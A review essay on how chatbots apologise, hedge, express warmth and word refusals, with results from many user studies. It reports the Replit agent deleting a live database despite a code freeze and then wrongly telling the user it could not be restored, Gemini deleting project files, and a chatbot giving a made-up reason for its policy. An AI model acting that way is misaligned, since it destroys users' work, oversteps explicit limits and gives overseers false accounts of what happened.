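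P(A over B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

If the explanatory apology had a score of 3, the empathic one 2 and the rote one 1, people would choose the explanatory apology over the empathic one 3/5 of the time and over the rote one 3/4 of the time. In practice, the researchers start with the choices people made and use a computer to find the scores that make those choices most probable.

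For each pair, the researchers also calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if people liked both apologies equally. Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three and treated only p-values below about 0.017 as significant.

| Mistake | Ranking, most popular first | Explanatory against empathic | Explanatory against rote | Empathic against rote |
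|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.005 |
| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | p = 0.001 | p = 0.333 | p < 0.001 |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | p = 0.205 | p = 0.040 | p = 0.434 |
| All three together | Explanatory, empathic, rote | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

For the wrong-time error, the three apologies ranked in a clear order. For the gender-bias error, the empathic apology did better than the other two, and the explanatory apology did no better than a rote "I'm sorry". For the invented citation, none of the differences between apologies was significant, so their ranking could be due to chance.

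The model gives each apology a single score, so an apology that half the people love and half hate may score the same as one that nobody minds. Its standard form also treats all 1,326 choices as independent, although each person made several, so the p-values are probably a little too low.

### Why people chose as they did

The wording of the apologies helps explain the bias result. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot said that its "biased assumption that a woman would be interested in teaching" matched stereotypes in its training data, which some participants took as an excuse or as blaming the data. In the empathic apology, it said that biased recommendations can unfairly limit people's choices, which admits that something was wrong with the advice. Participants also disagreed about whether there was anything to apologise for. In their comments on the bias, 40% described it as a minor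 error and 19% as a major one, and one person thought Alice was "overly sensitive".

Ashktorab and colleagues think people had no clear preference among the apologies for the invented citation because nothing quite like that error happens between humans. A person who made up a paper that anyone could look up would seem like a compulsive liar, and compulsive liars rarely apologise when caught. The wording may matter too. The chatbot explained the wrong time as a specific slip, but it explained the citation by saying that it produces answers from patterns without checking them. That is true of most of its answers, so Alice mainly learns that this could happen again.

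Participants also gave reasons for their choices. When they picked the explanatory apology, they said about half the time that they liked having an explanation. When they picked the rote one, they said 61% of the time that they liked how short and direct it was. They praised the empathic apology mainly for acknowledging the effect of the mistake (26%) and for its warm, sincere style (25%). Of those choosing the explanatory apology, 16% praised its human-like empathy although it contained no sympathy, perhaps because giving an explanation seems considerate in itself.

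The most common complaint about both longer apologies was unnecessary information, which people cited in 19% of rejections of the explanatory apology and 14% of rejections of the empathic one. They also complained of excuses or shifted blame in 12% of rejections of the explanatory apology. Complaints that the empathic apology was patronising, grovelling or uncannily human each appeared in less than 4% of rejections, and complaints about fake emotions in only 2%. These participants worried about fake emotion much less than philosophers do, but the empathic apology contained little of it, since it said nothing about the chatbot's own feelings apart from "so sorry".

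### Who preferred empathy

People who enjoy small talk with chatbots chose the empathic apology more often and the rote one less often. People with a stronger wish to understand, predict and control chatbots tended to prefer the explanatory one.

More surprisingly, people who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, though you might expect sympathy to appeal more to people who think the chatbot could mean it. The agency questions were about abilities such as understanding how others feel, telling right from wrong, making plans and showing self-restraint. Each point lower on the seven-point scale went with about 16% higher odds of choosing the empathic apology.

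Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who see a chatbot as mindless may value social warmth more because it makes the exchange feel more human. Liu and Sundar found a similar result and offer a simpler explanation, that such people hear sympathy as ordinary courtesy. Esterwood and Robert found the opposite pattern with a warehouse robot, but they measured trust, and people can enjoy a machine's courtesy without trusting it more.

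The agency result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested eight personal characteristics against each of the three apologies, and with 24 tests, about one should come out significant at the usual threshold by chance. With a p-value of 0.024, this result is the weakest of those they highlight.

### What the choices leave out

All three apologies say "I'm sorry", so the experiment can't show whether apologising is better than just giving the correct time. Some participants found the replies too long, and Ashktorab and colleagues suggest testing a version with no apology. The experiment also had no version that both explained and sympathised, although in Kox and colleagues' experiment with an artificial teammate, trust recovered best after a message that combined regret with an explanation.

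The empathic apology also tests only a narrow kind of emotional wording. It is mostly an empathic statement about Alice's trouble, preceded by a slightly stronger expression of regret. It includes no claim about the chatbot's own feelings, such as "I feel terrible", so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of such claims.

Above all, the researchers didn't measure how any apology affected trust. They asked participants whether they would trust the chatbot to be right next time, but they asked about each mistake, not each apology. People were more willing to trust the chatbot after it gave the wrong time than after it gave biased advice or invented a citation. Hong and colleagues had already found in a study of a delivery robot that an apology can be popular without increasing trust, so the ranking of apologies can't show how they affected trust.

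### Warm words and trust

Two other 2025 experiments did measure trust. Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025), in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, studied apologies that companies issue in a crisis. Their 464 participants read an apology with a warm or competent tone. Some were told that a human had written it, some that an AI had, and a control group was not told who wrote it.

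People found the human-written apologies more sincere and reacted to the AI-written ones with more negative emotion. Warmth made the human apologies more effective, and it also reduced the damage that AI authorship did to trust and forgiveness. So a warm tone can help even when readers know that AI wrote the apology. But here the company had done something wrong and the AI had only written the statement. Readers may resent a company for having a machine write its apology, a reason for resentment that doesn't apply when a chatbot apologises for its own wrong answer.

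*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) tested something closer to an ordinary chatbot error. The study recruited 512 people in China, most of them in their twenties and thirties, whose trust in AI doctors initially averaged 5.35 out of 7. Participants imagined asking an AI doctor about fish oil and read a conversation in which its advice conflicted with what they already knew. Trust fell to 3.19. They then read the AI doctor's attempt to put things right, and trust rose to 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss.

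That attempt came in eight versions. The chatbot either blamed itself for retrieving inaccurate information or blamed the user for providing too little. It then either gave detailed facts about doses, with links, or offered emotional support, including the line "I'll always be here with you, supporting and protecting your health". It appeared either as a human-like doctor or in a plain ChatGPT window.

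The researchers had expected the facts to repair more trust. On average the emotional support did slightly better, at 3.98 against 3.77, but this average hides a large difference between the two displays:

| Display | Emotional support | Facts about doses | Blamed itself | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like doctor | 4.26 | 3.81 | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Plain chat window | 3.72 | 3.73 | 3.96 | 3.49 |

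In the plain chat window, where most people use chatbots, emotional support made no difference, but blaming the user lowered trust by about half a point. Kim and Song found the reverse for machine-like agents, so basing a rule about blame on either study would be unwise.

Emotional support also helped more when the AI doctor blamed the patient than when it blamed itself. Trust in a doctor that blamed the patient was 3.99 with emotional support and 3.54 with facts, while trust in one that blamed itself was about 4 with either. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI doctors don't always need to take full responsibility. That is reasonable if the patient really did leave something out, but otherwise emotional support would let a system blame the patient for its own mistake and lose little trust.

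Part of the emotional effect may come from the questionnaire. One of its three trust questions was whether AI doctors are willing to look after patients' health, which is nearly the same as the promise in the emotional version. That question measures belief in the AI doctor's goodwill more than belief that its doses are right. The study also had no group that saw the error without a repair message, so we can't tell how much of the recovery in trust came from the messages.

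The most effective style of apology may also depend on the type of machine. *Polite or playful?*, a 2026 paper on service robots, reports three experiments in which polite and humorous apologies worked best when they suited the type of robot, warm or competent. The experiments measured how negatively people would speak of the business afterwards, rather than trust.

### "Panicked instead of thinking"

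In these experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations and knew what had gone wrong in the story. A real AI system has to produce its own explanation, which may be wrong.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code on a user's instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. When he questioned it, the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Tom's Hardware reports that it also said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted to score its bad behaviour, gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe.

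Much of this was a good apology by ordinary standards. The agent took full blame, admitting that it had run commands without permission and broken explicit instructions. But it was wrong about what Lemkin most needed to know, which was whether he could restore the database. It told him he couldn't, but LatestLY reproduces his post reporting that the restore function worked after all.

The word "panicked" also suggests the wrong remedy, because the natural advice to a person who makes a mistake in a panic is to stay calm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve the restore function, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes would have been needed whatever state the agent was in, because it had been able to reach live data while working in development. The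 agent's account was useful in one respect, since it said that it had reacted to database queries that came back empty. It could have kept the part that an engineer can check by saying, "The queries returned nothing, and I ran a command without permission."

It is hard to know whether the remorse itself misled Lemkin, because a flat statement that the data was gone might have convinced him just as well. He told Fortune that he now knows to challenge what the agent says.

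Unemotional explanations can be wrong too. Magnus and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. The chatbot declined and, when asked why, said that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected, it said that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy, shouldn't have mentioned copyright, and was sorry for the confusion. In another example, Google's Gemini attributed its assumption that a surgeon was a man to "a subconscious bias on my part".

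This makes the popularity of explanatory apologies a bit worrying. People in an experiment can say they like an explanation, but they usually can't check whether it's true. If developers train a chatbot on such preferences, it may learn to give plausible explanations whether or not they are true.

### Gemini's outbursts

Gemini produced more extreme apologies the same summer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates users' reports to between June and early August 2025. John D. Cook's *Self-loathing AI* (2025) quotes a case in which Gemini failed to fix some code, called itself a fool, apologised for "this complete and utter failure" and said it was deleting the project. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* reports that it did delete its files. Another response began with an ordinary "I am sorry for the trouble", then escalated through "I have failed you" to Gemini calling itself a disgrace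 to all possible and impossible universes. It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer.

After Gemini described itself as a wretched failure in one conversation, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behavior "an annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". But Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that when users asked Gemini about the problem, it told them that it had no feelings and that this was just a bug.

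A loop could explain why Gemini repeated a sentence 86 times, but not why the sentence was about disgrace. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) looked for a cause by giving nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly telling them that their answers were wrong. Another model then scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A polite "I apologize for repeatedly failing" scored 1 or 2, and complete breakdowns scored 9 or 10.

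Only Google's Gemini models and its openly available Gemma models often produced strongly distressed replies. More than 70% of eight-round conversations with the largest Gemma model reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with under 1% for models from other families. Gemini's replies were more coherent than Gemma's but still full of self-reproach. One included "my deepest, most sincere apologies for my persistent and frankly astounding inability" to solve the puzzle.

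The researchers then compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with their base versions, which have learned from text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The three base models were fairly similar, but the assistant training made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. The models therefore learned to express distress from human text, and the assistant training affected how much of it users saw. Google doesn't publish Gemini's base model, so the researchers could show this for Gemma but not for Gemini.

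The model's distressed replies were also easy to reduce. Soligo and colleagues took 280 of them, paired each with a calm reply to the same puzzle, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the model did no worse at mathematics or reasoning. Telling it to stay calm had worked less well. Signs of negative emotion inside the model also fell, so the training changed more than its wording. The researchers warn that this may not hold for more capable models, where training could remove the expression of distress without removing its cause.

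### Whether reports of feeling are accurate

A chatbot that says "I panicked" after a mistake is claiming that something like panic was present in the system and that it caused the error. Researchers can at least try to check both claims, but no current method can settle whether the system felt anything.

The simplest reason to doubt such reports is that models learn the words from human text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds Murray Shanahan's view that a chatbot plays a character, and that the same model can play one that claims to be conscious as easily as one that denies it. Gemini's two accounts of itself fit this view well.

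But the words have some connection to what happens inside the model. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have found patterns in them that correspond to emotions. When researchers artificially strengthen a pattern, which they call steering, the model's output changes accordingly. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) accepts that these patterns influence behaviour, but warns that a model might acquire them just by learning how people write about emotion. The patterns also respond to the emotions of any character in a text. If anyone had found a panic pattern in the Replit agent, it might have reflected Lemkin's alarm as much as the agent's own state.

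Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether models' reports match these patterns, using eight models and 100 conversations of ten turns each. They built a probe for each of four states, including happiness and focus, to measure how strongly the matching pattern appears in the activations. After each turn, they asked the model to rate itself, for example "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9", and compared the rating with the probe's measurement.

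The ratings poorly matched the state before the question. Only the happiness ratings were consistently linked to it, and even in the cases with a clear link, the probe explained on average 2% of the variation in the ratings. Over a conversation, the happiness ratings tended to rise while the happiness probe's readings fell. Asking the question also changed the state being rated. The ratings matched this new state better, with the probe explaining about 14% of the variation in the cases with a clear link.

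Steering a model along the happiness pattern usually changed its happiness rating in the expected direction, so the ratings weren't entirely made up. But a rating often matched the probe for a different state better than the probe for the state being rated, and a model's rating of itself resembled its rating of the user. Larger models were no better at reporting the state they were in before the question.

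These models were fairly small, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and the results concern ratings out of nine rather than apologies. The leading models of late 2026 may do better. Jack Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) give some reason to think so. Lindsey planted a concept in a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. Some models could do this, though inconsistently, and Lindsey considers some other self-reports to be made up. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) summarises similarly mixed evidence. For instance, models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can, but one study found that they have no special access to their own knowledge of language.

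A model's reports of its own feelings are hard to interpret in an apology. The user is asking about something that happened earlier, and their complaint has since changed the model's state. The model also has the record of the conversation, and in human writing, people who have just destroyed months of work often say they panicked. The model would say the same whether or not an internal pattern corresponding to panic had been active at the time. Its claim may not be entirely false, but a user can't learn much from it about what caused the mistake.

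### Whether a machine can apologise at all

An accurate report of regret might still not be an apology. Magnus and colleagues hold that chatbots can only apologise by rote, relying partly on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some sentences perform an act when the right person says them. A judge can convict a defendant by saying "guilty", but a spectator can't, even if the spectator is correct. Similarly, a chatbot could correctly state that its answer was wrong and still lack the standing to apologise for it.

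Magnus and colleagues add that an apology requires thoughts about oneself. Someone who hears "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry but doesn't start thinking "I am angry". Similarly, they argue, a model that has only read such sentences hasn't acquired first-person thoughts. A person who accepts an apology also treats the other side as accountable and able to change. Magnus and colleagues say that a chatbot's doing better next time wouldn't show a change of heart.

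One reply is that none of this matters for everyday use. Ashktorab and colleagues, who include all three people who made that argument, say it is enough for their purposes that the words would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. That standard is adequate for studying how people react, but it doesn't address the worry that users may mistake the words for a real apology.

The research on introspection supports a better reply to the point about first-person thoughts, because if a model can sometimes detect its own internal states, its "I" occasionally refers to something. The argument about standing still holds, since detecting a state isn't the same as regretting an action or being able to promise anything. Masad could make promises because he had the authority to change Replit's product. He listed the changes he would make, which met more of Nick Smith's conditions for a serious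 apology than anything the agent wrote.

#### Who is really to blame

Kureha (2023) argues in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* that a machine's apology can draw attention away from the people responsible. To apologise is to admit that you did something wrong and are responsible for it. "I'm sorry you had a bad day" only expresses sympathy, because it admits nothing. Current machines can't be responsible for what they do, so when one apologises, people may blame it and overlook the developers. The developers then have less reason to fix the problem, and users may trust a promise that nobody intends to keep.

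Kureha doubts that people treat a robot's apology like a scene in a film, going along with it without believing it. In surveys, people deny that robots have feelings but are fairly willing to say that robots can control themselves or tell right from wrong, the abilities that matter for blame. Fiction can also affect how people behave, perhaps more so when it responds to them.

Another reply is that the machine could send an error report to its developers whenever it apologises. Kureha thinks this helps but isn't enough, because the user can't tell whether anyone acts on the report. A person who apologises, by contrast, usually takes responsibility for putting things right.

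Kureha still doesn't want to ban these apologies. When Erica, a Japanese android, mishears someone and says sorry, the developers have done nothing seriously wrong and the slightly misplaced blame harms nobody. People also apologise for things that aren't their fault. But when Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted hate speech in 2016, the company had failed to prepare for obvious abuse, and it was right that Microsoft, not Tay, apologised. By this standard, a chatbot can say sorry for a wrong reservation time, but Replit itself needed to answer for the deleted database.

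How serious the problem is depends on whether users blame the machine. In a study by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants gave chatbots an average rating of 2.5 out of 7 for control over and responsibility for what they do. In their comments, 39% said that chatbots are just programs, and 31% named the humans behind them. Most participants seemed to know where the blame belonged, but they were answering a general question about chatbots. Someone who has just lost their data and is reading an agent's confession might answer differently. Kureha also expects young children to be more easily misled, because they don't always separate fiction from reality.

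## Whether "I" and apparent feelings change reliance on an AI's answers

A chatbot usually apologises after someone has noticed a mistake, but people much more often have to decide whether to rely on an answer without knowing if it is right. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. Experiments suggest that a chatbot makes people more careful when it admits doubt, especially if it says "I", and may make them less careful when it is warm.

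### Doubt in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Everyone could look things up, and all but one group also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated these answers in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of the answers were right.

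Some participants saw the AI's original answers. For others, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers with a hedge. One group read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and another read impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Neither wording expressed emotion. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

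| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Correct answers | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 2.91 |

Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who read "I'm not sure" agreed with the AI significantly less, had significantly less confidence in its answers and got significantly more questions right. Impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same direction. But the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in how much they wanted to use the system, so these results don't prove that "I" made the difference.

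First-person hedges didn't make the system seem more human, and all three groups rated its trustworthiness similarly. So the effect on people's answers probably didn't come from their treating the AI as a person.

### When relying less is better

The drop in agreement with the AI helped people here, although a company might see it as a failure. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 50%. People without AI did much better, largely because they looked things up. They reported searching the internet themselves for about 93% of questions, compared with 19% among people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

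Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the AI got right and wrong. The table shows how often people's own answers were correct:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges: unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges: hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
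| AI with first-person hedges: unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| AI with first-person hedges: hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |

Right answers from the AI that never hedged raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points, and its wrong answers lowered it by 31.7. If people reacted in the same way to a more reliable AI, we can work out how often it would have to be right before it helped them. Calling that share p, the gains and losses balance when:

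p × 10.6 = (1 − p) × 31.7

By this calculation, the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time to match people working without it.

The same calculation applies to first-person hedges, which lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Hedging therefore helps only if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they suggest that hedging at random would lower accuracy with a current model that gets most such questions right. For hedging to help, the model would have to hedge mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

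The two wordings also seem to differ in the table. People who read impersonal hedges were warier of the hedged answers, but they accepted unhedged wrong answers as readily as people who saw no hedges. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the unhedged answers too. Perhaps people take "It's not clear" as a comment on the question and "I'm not sure" as a comment on the system. When the researchers asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group cited the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group.

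This explanation is mine, and it would need its own experiment. If it is right, the phrases Kim and colleagues compared, "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear", differ in meaning as well as in pronoun.

How sure an answer sounds can affect reliance much more than whether it includes "I". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of the time when it opened with "I'm sure it's". Impersonal phrases had similar results, with 4% for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" and 92% for "With high certainty it's".

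### "I" against "the system"

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, came closer to isolating the pronoun's effect. They showed 2,165 American adults prewritten answers to 20 questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and was otherwise identical. Half of the participants also heard a computer voice read the answers.

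Cohn and colleagues found that a system's use of "I" had no overall effect on how human or trustworthy it seemed, how accurate or risky people thought its answers were, or whether they would check those answers elsewhere. The pronoun mattered only for some topics. With "I", people rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" made the medication answers sound as if they came from an expert and the career answers sound like personal opinion.

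The voice had a clearer effect, making the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate. This may be because people stopped noticing an opening they had read many times, whereas the voice continued through the whole answer. Participants did not have to act on the answers, so the experiment measured their opinions about reliance, not reliance itself.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison for 1,530 adults from four generations, again with no general effect of "I". Adults aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older adults did and rated its answers as less accurate, but the pronoun didn't affect them differently. Human-like descriptions of a product may also have little effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie (2024) gave 954 people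 descriptions of fictional AI systems and found that human-like language did not make them more likely to trust the systems overall.

The pronoun "I" alone seems to have little effect on reliance. It probably matters more in sentences that reveal something about the speaker, such as "I'm not sure," than in ones that reveal little, such as "Here's what I found."

### Advice from an AI that seems to feel

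Some people think a chatbot has feelings even if it never claims to have any. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether such people follow its advice more than others do. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

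The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer labeled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. This advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. When it contradicted them, people switched 58% of the time, which left them no more accurate than before.

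People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more subjective experience to it took its advice slightly less often. The researchers also asked directly whether ChatGPT was conscious. They found strong evidence that people who thought so did not follow its advice more often, although these people said they trusted ChatGPT more in general.

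Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts. On this view, a chatbot that says it "panicked" might make its factual corrections less convincing. Apparent feelings can persuade people to spare a robot that begs, but they don't make an AI more qualified to give population figures. They could, however, make people more willing to listen to its relationship advice.

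The researchers measured people's beliefs and didn't change the chatbot's wording, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference in how much advice people took. For example, people who often used companion apps were more likely to think ChatGPT was conscious and also took less of its advice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the effect stated in its title, which makes it plausible that emotional wording could change these beliefs too. It is still unclear whether that change would affect how much advice people take.

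A later experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), also found a gap between ratings and behaviour. Participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but their donation decisions were no different.

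### Sympathetic advice

In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, a 2024 conference paper, Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues tested legal chatbots for tenants. The 277 participants imagined a dispute with a Chicago landlord, and half of them read a version of the story written to make them angry. Some participants then read a page of frequently asked questions, while the rest used one of two chatbots that followed the same fixed legal rules. The empathic chatbot wrote "your landlord" instead of "the landlord", suggested "Let us think this through" and said "We truly care about you".

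Among people who read the calm version, empathic wording raised the chatbot's trustworthiness score from 15.6 to 17.6 on a scale from 4 to 28. Among the angry participants, it made little difference (15.7 without empathy and 15.2 with it), and the plain page of questions scored highest, at 16.8. This matters for apologies because someone who has just caught a chatbot in a mistake may well be annoyed.

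The result needs replicating, partly because the paper is inconsistent about which groups read the angry version. Its claim that empathy made the chatbot more helpful is also weak, since the effect was significant in only some analyses. The chatbot used a script, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to the more flexible sympathy of a language model.

Kadambi and colleagues, whose chatbot ran on the older Gemini 2.0 model, also varied its warmth. Participants trusted the warmest version about 0.6 points more than the coldest on a seven-point scale, a much smaller gain than competence produced. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came from raising it from minimal to medium.

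Su's University of Washington thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, examined whether people would follow a chatbot's advice. In the study, 227 people read a chatbot's reply to a woman named Anna, who was worried about either an account security alert or a disease outbreak. The precise reply was a short list of steps. In the supportive reply, the chatbot gave similar steps but also said it understood her unease and asked about her worries.

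Su measured trust in the chatbot's competence separately from trust that it cares. The supportive reply raised trust in its care by about 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. It may also have lowered trust in its competence by about 0.26 points, though that difference wasn't quite significant. People who trusted the chatbot's competence were more likely to say that they would follow its advice in Anna's place. Trust in its care predicted this only when Anna's situation was low-risk.

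Participants reported only their intentions, and nobody had to change a password. The supportive reply was also several times as long as the precise one and was the only one to use "I", so the experiment can't separate the effect of sympathy from the effects of length and the pronoun.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured whether people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot to help. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but for some participants the chatbot said Asian elephants. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, but the researchers made both chatbots wrong exactly half the time.

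When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than the neutral one. They could check anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and some people always checked while others never did. Participants earned ten pence per question, so they probably had little at stake. The effect of warmth here fits Su's finding that trust in a chatbot's care matters when the risk is low. Warmth might increase overreliance less when a mistake would be serious.

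### Doubt and warmth together

These results make more sense if people infer different things from "I" and from warmth. "I'm not sure, but I think the museum closes at five" reminds people that the speaker could be wrong, which gives them a reason to check. "I hope you have a lovely visit! The museum closes at five" suggests that the speaker means well, which may make people more willing to accept the closing time, although good intentions are no evidence that it is right.

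This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested doubt and warmth together. A chatbot could easily combine them by saying "I'm so sorry, I gave you the wrong time. It closes at five." Admitting the mistake might make people check the new time, while the warmth might make them accept it. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could vary the admission and the warmth separately, make some corrections wrong, and count how often people accept the wrong ones.

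## How people react to differently worded refusals

After a refusal, unlike after a corrected mistake, the user has no new answer to judge and must decide whether to accept the refusal, reword the request, argue or leave. Researchers have mostly asked people to rate refusals instead of observing what they do next. In these ratings, people consistently dislike a bare refusal and mind it less when it comes with a reason, a suggestion or some of the information they wanted. None of the main studies changed only the apology, so it is still unknown whether "I'm sorry" makes any difference.

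### Reasons, suggestions and tone

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of refusal in two studies. One study dealt with requests beyond the chatbot's technical abilities, and the other with requests that its policies ruled out. The baseline style was a brief refusal without a reason. The other three were factual, opinionated and diverting. Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, later adapted these three for a chatbot that refuses to help with creative writing, and their versions show how the styles differ:

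| Style | What it adds | Example, after a request for the start of a story |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The AI lacks the ability | "As an AI, I do not possess the creative capabilities to…" |
| Opinionated | The request is inappropriate | "It is inappropriate to rely on AI for this…" |
| Diverting | Other things the user could do | "Visit a relevant location and describe it…" |

Participants in the 2024 studies found the baseline refusals more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting refusals. But the styles differ in the information they give and probably in length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an apology.

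Qin and colleagues asked 22 creative writers to react to a chatbot that refused ordinary requests in five tones. They wanted to know whether the refusals could make writers think about how much they rely on AI. In the standard tone, the chatbot opened with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." In the romantic tone, it wrote "My dearest, I must gently decline your request", and in the humorous tone, it said that its "creativity circuits just did a backflip and fainted". The other two tones were inspirational and critical.

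Qin and colleagues used "I'm sorry" for the standard tone because the phrase is so common in refusals, which fits the idea that people hear it as a convention and not as a feeling. One writer in a preparatory session had suggested an "empathetic" tone, but it isn't one of the five in the study. The researchers conclude that reactions depended on the individual, including what the writer believed about writing and what role they gave the AI. This suggests that no single wording will suit everyone. The study can't show how much any one phrase matters, though, because it relied on 22 interviews and the tones changed nearly every word of the message.

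### Partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison and also varied the user's reason for asking. Each of their 480 American participants used four chatbots, one for each sensitive area: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, participants saw two prepared questions, each with a motive to imagine. For example, they might imagine asking how companies prevent network intrusions as an IT specialist protecting an employer, or as a hacker trying to get past the defences.

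For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives and refused those with harmful motives. For the rest, they did the reverse. Each participant rated eight replies, including one of each of four kinds of refusal, for a total of 3,840 sets of ratings. The researchers count a partial answer, which they call partial compliance, as a kind of refusal. GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance.

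The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, worked out from the effects that Zheng and colleagues report:

| Reply | What the user reads | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |
| Refusal with a reason | "I cannot assist with that because…" | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | A refusal and an offer of related information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
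| Partial answer | General information without the specifics | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Full answer | Everything the user asked for | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |

Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points over a direct refusal, and giving a partial answer raised it by about 2. Willingness to use the chatbot again also rose, from 2.5 after a direct refusal to 4.3 after a partial answer and 5.5 after a full one.

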